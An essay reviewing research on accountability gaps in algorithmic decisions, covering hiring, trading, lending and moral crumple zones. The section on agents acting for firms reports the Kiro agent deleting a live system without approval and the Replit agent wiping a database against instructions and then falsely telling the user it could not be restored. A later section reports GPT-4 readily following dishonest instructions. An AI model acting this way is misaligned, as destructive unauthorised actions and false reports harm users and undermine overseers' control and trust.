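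Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have considerable discretion over individual cases. Software has moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the resulting accountability gap only for public agencies. Something similar happens when a bank's recruiters lose their discretion to a vendor, but a bank doesn't owe the public the same explanations that a benefits office does.

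The last kind, active responsibility, concerns preventing future harm. People who build or run a system may not realise that this is part of their job, or they may know it and lack the training or will to act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine an IT manager who sincerely believes that her products help the public and that their effect on people's privacy is not her concern.

These gaps need separate remedies. If a director of the bank agreed to take the blame for every hiring error, the graduate would know whom to blame but still not know why the bank rejected her. The bank could have closed the gap in active responsibility before she applied by assigning someone to ask whether those fifty analysts were a sensible benchmark.

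### Whether missing blame does any harm

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic. According to Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that this has to be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense. He argues that calling something a responsibility gap already implies an objection to it, just as calling something a calamity implies that it bothers somebody. He may be right about what the term means, but a trading firm would still want to know what it loses when nobody can be blamed.

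Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention that blame gives people a reason to be careful, helps victims get compensation, and gives people who have been wronged a proper target for their anger. Insurance can compensate investors without anyone being at fault, and Matthias himself notes that societies already spread the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance. A firm can also encourage care by cutting the whole desk's bonus after a large loss, whoever caused it. But it can't easily replace the target for anger. That probably matters little to an investor who has his money back, but more to an applicant who thinks the bank treated her unfairly.

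Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, goes further than Königs. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates any gap in responsibility. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. People often take responsibility for things that weren't their fault. If a dog that has always been gentle bites a visitor, a decent owner will apologise, pay the doctor and buy a muzzle, even though she wasn't careless. The head of the trading desk could likewise explain the loss, compensate the clients and change the program.

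This answer works when someone is willing to take responsibility. But a firm that expects a lawsuit may tell its staff to admit nothing, and the graduate can't make anyone at the bank volunteer. Part of the dispute is also much older than AI. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that it depends on how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks being responsible means deserving resentment will still see a gap after the head of the desk has apologised, because she did nothing to deserve it.

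### Decisions that people cannot follow

Even when someone accepts the blame for a decision, there may be nobody who understands it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Like Cobbe and colleagues, he treats this problem as separate from secrecy.

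Danaher illustrates the point with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side, and workers need the software to plan their routes when they fetch them. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody could do the job without the software. Danaher fears that governments will adopt such systems one at a time, for good reasons, until people take part in public decisions only in the way these workers take part in running the warehouse.

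Danaher thinks these systems have real benefits and doesn't want to dismantle them, but he doubts the usual safeguards. A person who reviews a decision can't do much if no one can interpret the model. If only experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them. He also considers giving people software to help them keep up. In chess, he notes, teams of a person and a computer once played better than either alone, but top players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. If people help such a team most by deferring to the software, working with it won't give them much of a say.

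His argument concerns coercive public decisions, so it does not directly apply to a bank choosing its staff. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* questions it even for governments, arguing that opacity makes a system illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to them. But inside a firm, not understanding a system also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If the head of the trading desk doesn't know why the program sold, she can apologise sincerely but may still not know what to change before it trades again.

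### Blame that falls on the nearest employee

After an accident, people seldom conclude that nobody was responsible. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they often blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

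One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part, but had not yet replaced it on this plane.

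Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The driver may have been watching a television programme, so she may have been partly at fault. But an employee in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong and still take far more blame than her share of control justifies.

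Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases don't show how common this is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't see that anything was wrong, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely right after a well-publicised accident. If so, the hiring manager is fairly safe, because a rejected applicant rarely makes the news, but the trader on duty is not, because his employer will want to know within hours who was watching the screen.

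The trading loss could support both Matthias's worry and Elish's. The trader couldn't have predicted the sale or stopped it in time, so Matthias would think it unfair to blame him. But his firm might blame him anyway, because he was on duty and had an off switch. Matthias and Elish differ more over whether anyone else had control. Matthias thinks that in some cases nobody had enough, but in Elish's accidents designers and managers had a good deal of it, and the blame fell on the wrong people.

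### Agents that act for firms

Firms now give language-model agents permission to change live systems, which makes both problems more pressing. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) draw on an incident database and a blog post to describe an incident from December 2025. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service. It deleted the live system and rebuilt it without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve changes but had not extended that rule to agents.

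Medsker and Virmani call the engineer a moral crumple zone and write that no human could have prevented the failure. That can't be quite right, since narrower permissions, which they recommend, would have prevented it. But that doesn't mean the engineer was the one at fault. Whoever was in charge of the approval rule could have applied it to Kiro, and had at least as much influence over the result as the engineer did.

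Another of their cases involves Replit, whose agent writes software. In 2025 Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, told it not to touch his live data. It wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then told him he could not restore it, but he restored it by hand. Matthias's lift was unpredictable, but it could not mislead the people investigating it. An agent that gives false answers makes it harder for people to know what it has done, as well as what it will do.

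Even so, these cases support Matthias's critics more than they support Matthias. The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction, but withholding access to the data would have stopped it. Replit later began automatically separating customers' test data from their live data. Now that such failures are public, a firm that lets an agent delete its records can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the result.

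A firm may still try to blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the customer C$812.

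## The view that the firm already answers for its systems

The Air Canada customer won compensation without having to name an employee who had made a mistake. The airline used a chatbot to advise its customers, so it had to answer for the advice. Some business ethicists think firms should answer for AI decision systems in general the same way. A firm chooses its software, profits from it and can stop using it, and it already answers for employees whose behaviour it can't fully predict.

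### Martin's argument

Martin (2019), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, applies this view to the firms that develop algorithms. She argues that algorithms carry value judgements, because they have moral consequences, support or undermine ethical principles, and affect people's rights and dignity. For example, when pymetrics scored applicants by how closely they resembled a bank's current analysts, it built in a view of what a good analyst is.

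Algorithms also divide up the work of deciding. If a hiring manager sees only a red or green label, he can't weigh the evidence because whoever designed the screen left it out. Martin concludes that a firm which designs an algorithm to keep people from taking responsibility for a decision should itself answer for the ethical consequences. Matthias thought responsibility could disappear when people lose control of a machine, but on Martin's account it passes to the firm that designed the machine to work without them.

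A companion article, *Designing Ethical Algorithms* (Martin, 2019), builds the argument around mistakes. Every way of making decisions produces some, so a mistake need not be anyone's fault, but people have to be able to find mistakes, judge how much they matter and correct them. Martin imagines a machine that glues a shipping label onto each finished product and ships it immediately. Defective products reach customers because the designer removed the point where somebody could have caught them. She accepts lack of intention as an excuse for making a mistake, but not for failing to provide any way to deal with mistakes.

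A hiring system can recommend an unsuitable applicant, which is a false positive, or reject a suitable one, which is a false negative. The way it decides can also be wrong, whatever the result, for instance if it considers an applicant's marital status. An employer making an offer usually worries most about false positives. Martin points out that an employer may prefer them when choosing whom to interview, because being too inclusive at that stage brings in a more diverse group. A vendor that sets the cut-off therefore chooses for the employer which mistake to risk.

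False negatives are harder to find, but Martin thinks firms can find them when they care enough, citing Amazon, which looks for them in its marketing. The software turned down about 1,000 applicants per position on average, and the bank could have interviewed ten of them. Ten interviews would reveal little, but a bank that did this for fifty positions would have 500. It would still have to hire some of these people to learn how they performed at work.

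### Inscrutability as a design choice

A vendor may answer that nobody can understand its model well enough to find the mistakes. If that is because the vendor keeps the model secret, the vendor has made a choice. Complexity is a better excuse, and Martin quotes Jenna Burrell, who thinks useful machine-learning models are unavoidably complex to some degree. Martin still believes that firms can rarely justify inscrutability, and notes that companies, including Enron, have long used "it's complicated" to hide wrongdoing. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

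Martin's proposals don't depend on her being right about complexity, because they don't require anyone to read a model's weights. She wants developers to build in two features. The first, which she calls social embeddedness, lets users compare a result with similar cases and see how it could have come out differently. The second, reflection, lets them go back and change the result. A vendor could show the hiring manager how an applicant's score compares with other people's, let him alter an input to see how the score changes, and let him reopen a rejection. Bommasani and colleagues could score applicants for jobs those applicants had never applied to, so at least some of these comparisons were possible with the pymetrics models.

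If a system lets its users both see and correct its mistakes, Martin thinks much of the responsibility shifts to them. If it lets them do neither, the developer carries the burden. Either ability is of little use without the other. For example, a manager who can reopen any rejection but can't compare the cases doesn't know which one to reopen.

Martin's standard requires that users actually be able to identify, judge and correct mistakes, so a vendor can't meet it just by adding an override button and blaming the manager for not pressing it. But whether users can do this depends partly on how much time their employer gives them, which the vendor doesn't control.

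She gives three grounds for the developer's duty. First, developers are in a unique position, because if they don't provide for mistakes, nobody can easily do so later. Second, a firm that sells software to courts or employers joins their community and takes on its norms, so a company that wants to keep its method secret shouldn't sell to courts, where defendants are entitled to due process. Third, making such value judgements is part of being a good computer scientist. The first ground is the strongest. The third is weaker, because a developer who thinks governance is the customer's job disagrees about what the profession involves.

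Martin also suggests that the more a decision matters to society, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. She thinks COMPAS had too large a role in sentencing, where defendants couldn't question the factors behind their scores. This is doubtful as a general rule, because important decisions are also where greater accuracy would help people most. It works better as a requirement that firms make stronger provisions for mistakes that do more damage.

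### When no employee is at fault

The Kiro failure suggests that a firm can be to blame even when nobody who works there is. If nobody at Amazon had the job of asking whether its two-person approval rule should cover software agents, every engineer might have done her own job properly. The failing would still be Amazon's, because Amazon decides what its employees' jobs are.

A firm can make a decision that none of its members supports. A bank might agree to buy a hiring system only if it is accurate, fair and easy to supervise, and have a committee of three vote on each condition separately. Anna doubts that the system is accurate, Ben doubts that it is fair, and Carla doubts that managers will have time to supervise it. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank buys a system that all three members think it should reject. Philip Pettit and other philosophers of group agency use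 cases like this to argue that an organisation's judgements can differ from those of its members, and that it can deserve blame in its own right. The bank could have noticed the problem by adding a final vote on the purchase.

Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019) add a reason to look at the firm as well as its engineers in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*. Developers make value judgements as part of their jobs, and corporations largely control the design choices. If a firm ignores the ethics of design, its engineers will still make those judgements, but without thinking them through.

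One difficulty for this view is that fining the bank takes money from shareholders, and perhaps bonuses from some employees, who did nothing wrong. Blaming the bank can also protect a director who ignored a warning. But people can blame both, and the director is at fault however badly the bank organised its purchases. Some people may also doubt that a bank, which feels no guilt, is a proper target for resentment. This doubt matters less for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a bank can explain itself, answer questions and pay.

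A firm deserves blame only if it did something wrong, and the $3 million trading loss may have been bad luck. Even then, the investment firm could owe its clients compensation, as firms sometimes do for harms they took reasonable care to prevent. So this view closes the responsibility gap in two ways. In some cases the organisation was at fault, but people missed this because they looked only for a guilty individual. In others nobody was at fault, but the firm can still compensate the people harmed.

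### Dividing duties between vendor and deployer

The bank didn't build its hiring system, and pymetrics didn't hire the bank's analysts. Martin lists questions that a firm's executives should ask about an algorithm and others that its development team should ask. If the executives work for the deployer and the developers for the vendor, her questions suggest this division of duties:

| Task | Deployer | Vendor |
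|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes | Work out what mistakes are possible in this decision and how staff will notice them | Measure how often each kind occurs and compare the results with human decisions |
| Judging mistakes | Decide which kind is worse and how many are tolerable | Check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group or violate the norms of the setting |
| Correcting mistakes | Decide who should correct them | Allow correction before a decision takes effect, and stop the same mistake from recurring |
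| Setting the system's role | Decide how important the decision is and how much to leave to the software | Provide a suitable level of automation and the means to compare and review results |

The bank has to do its share because, unlike the vendor, it knows what its analysts do all day, which of them do it well, and why it put those fifty in the benchmark group. The vendor, pymetrics, could see results from many employers and test its method across all of them, which no single bank could do. Each should therefore tell the other what it knows. A vendor that finds a weakness in its games and keeps quiet has failed in its duty, even if the bank makes the final decision under their contract.

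Martin says that an inscrutable system relieves its user of the burden. This is fair to the hiring manager, who didn't choose the system and may have no way to question it. It would be much too generous to a bank that could have asked for comparisons and error rates but bought a black box without them, because that bank chose not to be able to find its mistakes.

One of Martin's cases shows how both companies can be at fault. Catherine Taylor lost the chance of a job at the Red Cross because an automated file attributed damaging facts about someone else to her. The same mistake later led to the rejection of her application for federal housing, but this time an official questioned whether the file had identified the right person. The Red Cross could have questioned the file too, but its reliance on the file doesn't lessen the fault of whoever compiled it.

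Holding one party more responsible therefore doesn't make the others less so. If the vendor sells a test it knows to be unreliable and the bank uses it without checking, the graduate can blame each of them fully. The vendor and the bank can settle separately, in their contract, how to split the cost of compensating her.

### What managers say about accountability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a principle that organisations developing, deploying or operating AI should be accountable for its proper functioning. Its research suggests that many firms have not worked out what this means internally. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered software that instructs, monitors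 or evaluates workers. Some of this software uses AI, but much simpler tools also count.

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of the survey, reports that 28% of managers whose firms used such tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. This was the most common concern, followed by being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health, at 27% each. Nearly two thirds of managers had at least one concern. Yet 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions, and nearly 90% said their firms had at least one measure to govern them, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel.

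These answers are good evidence that many managers don't know who is supposed to answer for a mistake. This is serious because a manager who doesn't know whom to tell may tell nobody. But the survey doesn't show how often the software was wrong or whether anyone put the mistakes right. Although 28% of managers reported unclear accountability, it wasn't necessarily clear for the other 72%. Managers who never hear about mistakes have little reason to worry about who answers for them, and some may want to present their firm in a good light. Workers might have answered very differently.

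The figures also don't show whether governance measures work. US managers reported the most concerns, but their firms also used the most tools, including many that monitor and evaluate staff. A firm might adopt guidelines because it has problems, or managers might notice more problems because they learned from the guidelines what to look for. To find out, researchers would have to trace what happened to actual mistakes in firms with different measures.

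### Giving a machine only a goal

Firms often tell software what to achieve without specifying how. If a sales director asked a pricing program to raise profits and it misled customers, she could truthfully say that she never told it to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on how people behave when they can give instructions like hers. The experiments involved more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

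The first study randomly assigned 597 people to different ways of reporting ten die rolls. They earned one cent for each point reported, and everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and one who claimed a six every time earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

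- They wrote a rule saying what to report for each number on the die.
- They chose example data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a complete cheat, and the machine learned from it.
- They set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose example data and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second study, 801 people could decide whether to use a machine, and the results were very similar among those who did.

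Since participants in the first study were randomly assigned a method, these figures imply that around 80% of people would report honestly themselves but turn the dial away from accuracy. That estimate depends on counting every setting other than full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and a person who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of it as lying. Köbis and colleagues would say this is the danger, because the dial lets people profit from dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. They got similar results when they changed the labels to refer only to how far the machine should prioritise profit.

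However, people didn't seek out the vaguer methods. In the second study, about half chose to delegate, whichever method was on offer. When participants in a later study wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, and no more often from a language model than from a person. In a further study, people reported income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income, only slightly less than the 85% they told people to declare.

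The larger difference was that GPT-4 obeyed more often than people did. When told to be completely dishonest about the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and people 42%, even though the people earned more by complying. In the tax study the figures were 61% and 26%. These language models are now out of date, so the rates may not hold for current ones. That doesn't affect the results for people using rules, examples or the dial, because those machines were simple programs.

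Firms should therefore be more careful with software than with staff, because an employee may refuse an improper instruction. If a firm replaces her with software that obeys, it loses a safeguard it never had to set up, and it should supply another. Köbis and colleagues found that a specific ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on most of the models. The sales director should likewise say which methods are off limits and check what the program does.

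The experiments involved a few cents and strangers who would never meet, so they don't show how often company directors will cheat. A director has more to gain, but also has colleagues and auditors who might notice, and a reputation to lose. Firms also delegated dishonesty to people long before AI, by setting sales targets and not asking how staff met them. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour in a different kind of game.

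Vague rules can have a similar effect on the people a machine checks. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person or a machine could detect and penalise false reports of die rolls. When a machine did the checking, people cheated by a larger amount if its rules were ambiguous than if they were transparent. A firm that keeps its fraud-detection rules vague to stop people gaming them may therefore make cheating worse.

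If a firm gives an AI system only a goal, "we never told it to do that" is a poor excuse. The firm chose to leave the method open, and it had good reason to expect that some available methods would be dishonest.

### Responsibility on paper

All this shows who ought to answer for a system, but not that anyone does. Martin, Shilton and Smith write that firms must restrain themselves partly because outside oversight of new technology is still undeveloped. That is a good reason for self-restraint, but it also means that a firm may have a duty that no forum enforces.

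Even with a forum, responsibility helps some victims much more than others. Air Canada's customer could show that the advice was wrong without knowing how the chatbot worked, and an investor can see that $3 million is missing. The graduate can't show that her rejection was a mistake, so even if the bank accepts full responsibility for any hiring errors, she is no better off until someone can establish that it made one in her case.

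A sensible response would be to put the burden of proof on the firm. If the bank can't give evidence that its system works for applicants like her, it shouldn't be able to rely on her lack of evidence that the system failed. This would also give firms a reason to buy software they can examine. Some firms would have to defend good decisions, though, so the rule makes most sense where a wrong decision does serious harm.

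*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that delegating important tasks to computers was eroding accountability. For example, a vendor can say that it only makes recommendations, while the bank says that it relied on the vendor's expertise. Both statements may be true, but neither excuses the company that makes it. The graduate may still have to pursue both companies, each with documents the other lacks. A court may even have to decide whether the vendor can be sued for discrimination, as a lawsuit over the vendor Workday's hiring software shows.

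The simplest remedy would be to let her complain to the bank, which would have to answer her and could then recover its costs from the vendor. That works if the bank is large enough to insist on records, tests and a right to inspect the system before it buys. A shop with six employees can't insist on any of these. It can refuse to buy the software, but if every vendor offers the same terms, it will have to do without or answer for a system it couldn't examine.

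## The view that automated decisions can serve people better

The fair comparison for an automated rejection is how a person would have handled the same application. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers looked at each résumé for an average of six seconds and spent 80% of that time on six items, including the applicant's name, current job and education. It also cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with typically African-American names drew far fewer callbacks than similar résumés with common white names.

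Kleinberg and colleagues argue that investigators can find out much more about why software rejected an applicant than about why a manager did, which makes discrimination easier to prove and correct. A manager accused of discrimination can lie, or sincerely give a reason he made up afterwards, because people often don't know why they chose as they did. He may also judge the same résumé differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, and nobody can inspect his reasoning and correct it. The researchers don't claim that software is objective, and they think it would be dangerous to assume so.

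### Changing one fact about an applicant

US law forbids employers to treat someone worse because of race or sex (disparate treatment). It also restricts rules that burden one group more than others without a good enough business reason (disparate impact). In both kinds of case, someone has to work out what caused the gap between the groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a hiring model consists of two algorithms. The trainer takes records of past workers and an outcome to predict, such as sales, and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. Even if nobody can read the screener, an investigator who has access to it can run it as often as she likes.

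Suppose the bank replaced its games with a model that scores résumés, and two applicants are identical except that one took a year off work:

| | Years of experience | Test mark | Career break | Score | Result (cut-off 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 4 | 72 | None | 0.54 | Recommend |
| Applicant B | 4 | 72 | 1 year | 0.47 | Do not recommend |

The career break lowers B's score by 0.07 points, which is enough to turn a recommendation into a rejection. The investigator can then repeat the test for every applicant. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied, and the model recommended 510 of the women and 570 of the men. She deletes every career break, reruns all 2,000 applications, and gets 600 recommendations for each group. So the breaks account for the whole gap, presumably because more of the women had taken one.

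She would have missed this if she had changed only the applicants' sex. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, that change has no effect, and the bank can truthfully say that its software is never given an applicant's sex. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such a model may still use features correlated with sex, so an investigator has to test those too.

The bank might reply that people who take breaks do worse as analysts. The investigator can check this by training the model without that feature and seeing how much accuracy it loses. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two models, the first of which selects workers who are 1% more productive but hires 10% fewer people from minorities. Running both shows how much productivity the firm would give up by using the second model. A court would still have to decide whether the extra productivity justifies the harm.

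Nobody could test a hiring manager this way. If the investigator shows him the same résumé twice, he will remember it. If she asks what he would have done without the career break, he can only guess, and he has reason to guess in his own favour. His past decisions may not help either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years, and twenty qualifications might matter, probably no two applicants are similar enough to compare. Experiments with invented names avoid these problems because employers don't know anyone is testing them. But they only show how employers behave on average, not why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant.

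The table assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, as the pymetrics models did, but systems built on language models may not. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) describes simulated screening in which one agent acted for the candidate and another for the employer, and some selections were not repeated when the simulation was rerun. A single changed result from such a system would prove very little, so an investigator would have to submit each version of a résumé many times and compare how often each got through. This would still be much easier than testing a manager.

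### The records behind a model

Kleinberg and colleagues make their argument on the condition that the law requires firms to store the training data, the outcome they chose to predict and the features they made available to the model, and to open it all to examination. Without such safeguards, they think discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

The records matter because running a model shows what it does, but not whether the firm gave it a sensible task. A police force that trains a model to predict arrests will favour recruits who are likely to make arrests, and may pass over those who would get on well with the public. A firm that trains a model to predict whom its managers would hire will reproduce the managers' prejudices. Managers seldom state exactly what they are looking for, but in the graduate's case the records would show which analysts the bank had used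 as its benchmark, and a court could ask why.

A model's mistakes can go undetected even when the records are complete. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a man who feels threatened by very capable women and so hires only women who interviewed badly. If interview performance predicts job performance, a model that learns from his hires will underestimate the women who apply later. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. It comes from the blind spot that Kim described, and it also limits outside investigators, who could see that the model gave women low scores but couldn't show from the firm's data that the scores were wrong.

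Hiding race or sex from a model can make it less fair. Suppose managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model that can't tell men from women has to interpret everyone's ratings the same way, so it underrates the women. A model that can tell them apart will learn from the sales records that the women's ratings mean nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated college admissions with data on US students, holding the share of admitted students with low grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the class when the model ignored race and 19% when it used race. Courts would be very uncomfortable with using race this way, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this discomfort might be a mistake, at least for algorithms.

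### Interviews by a voice agent

Being able to prove discrimination helps applicants less if the software does a worse job than the people it replaces. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether it does in job interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

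Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Each eligible applicant was randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna used the recruiters' interview guide and said it was an AI at the start of the call. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and in every group a human recruiter decided whom to hire.

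| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human (13,557) | AI (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. Of those who started, about 82% in each group lasted the month, so the 17% increase came from more applicants starting work, not from workers staying longer. When PSG's recruiters were asked to predict the results, 36% thought the AI group would get fewer offers and only 15% thought it would get more.

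Anna may have done better because it covered more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of PSG's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that Anna's interviews were more consistent and that the workers hired after Anna interviewed them were no less productive.

However, the experiment also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters judged their own interviews, but Anna's were judged by a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant and had only a recording and transcript. Some of the extra offers may have come from separating the interviewer from the judge. PSG could have tested this by having one recruiter hold the interview and another make the decision. Anna also drew out more of the back-and-forth conversation that recruiters tend to reward, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting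 Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent interview can reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job. This is less of a concern for a call centre than it would be for the bank.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked Anna over a recruiter. This is only weak evidence that they thought Anna was fairer, because Anna could also interview them at any hour, including as soon as they received the invitation. Chicago Booth Review reports that the researchers' explanations include convenience, perceived fairness and a more standardised interview. Applicants who chose Anna also had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter.

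PSG surveyed applicants too, though only 14% of those it invited completed the survey. About 3% of respondents in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6% in the human group. Respondents rated the AI interview as less natural. Transcripts show that 5% of Anna's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed.

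Automating the interview also moved work to a later stage, as Susser would expect. Among people who applied remotely and later started a job, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, probably because recruiters had to find time to review interviews they hadn't conducted.

Because recruiters made every decision, the experiment can't show that software would choose better than they do. It doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed. Nor does it establish whether equally able men and women had the same chance of an offer, since people can suffer discrimination without noticing it. The main results cover one month of work, in an industry where as many as 60% of workers may leave within a year. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Google's cloud research programme was among the funders, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post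 at PSG after the study ended.

### Accuracy, fairness and accountability

The call-centre results concern how well a hiring process works. They provide much less evidence about whether it is fair to different groups, and none about accountability. Improving one of these may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Accuracy and fairness sometimes improve together. New York judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial have to estimate who will come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues report a model that estimates this from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They calculate from past cases that judges who followed it could jail 42% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants made up nearly 90% of those in jail, so they would benefit most. Real judges, however, might not follow the model.

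In lending, the evidence is mixed. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Fuster and colleagues found that machine-learning credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial disparities. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reviews other research and concludes that algorithmic lending reduces discrimination without eliminating it. Both findings could be right if the new models produce worse outcomes for minority borrowers than older formulas did, but better outcomes than loan officers did. A borrower's prospects would then depend on whether the software replaced a formula or a loan officer.

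In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. If a lender judges risk equally well for everyone, it shouldn't earn systematically less from one group than from another. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned the platform less, which suggests it had offered them relatively good terms. Coots and colleagues traced this to the underwriting model, which overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers.

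The platform's model left out race and gender to comply with fair-lending law, and Coots and colleagues show that including them would correct both errors. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a model may need to use such facts to treat people fairly. But people might object, since Black borrowers would presumably have to pay more. A more accurate model can't settle the disagreement between people who think fairness means charging borrowers according to their risk and those who think a lender should never consider race. The audit also covers only loans that the platform made, so it can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

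Correcting the model also wouldn't make the platform accountable. Women who borrowed next year might get a better price, but those who had already overpaid wouldn't know it, so they would have no reason to ask for their money back. Conversely, a bank might be accountable, explaining every rejection and paying whatever a court ordered, yet keep using a test that picks poor analysts.

Applicants may want to be able to question a decision only to catch mistakes, or they may value the chance for its own sake. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) examined this in an experiment with 1,919 participants and different hiring procedures. The less participants thought an employer had the right to decide in a given way, the more they intended to withdraw their application (a correlation of −0.46). This suggests that employers might lose applicants by using procedures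 that applicants consider illegitimate, though a correlation can't show that these doubts caused the intention to withdraw.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that few studies directly compare the fairness of people and software. The research it cites on how fair people think AI is has mixed results. Employees in one study thought AI appraisals were fairer than the average manager's, while applicants in another thought AI screening was less fair than human screening. So it is too early to say that automated hiring is generally fairer than human hiring, even though investigators could often test it more thoroughly.

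### Who can run the tests

The graduate can't rerun the bank's model, because she has neither the model nor the other applicants' records. Kleinberg and colleagues expect lawyers to obtain these through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But she would first need grounds to sue, and the rejection alone doesn't give her any.

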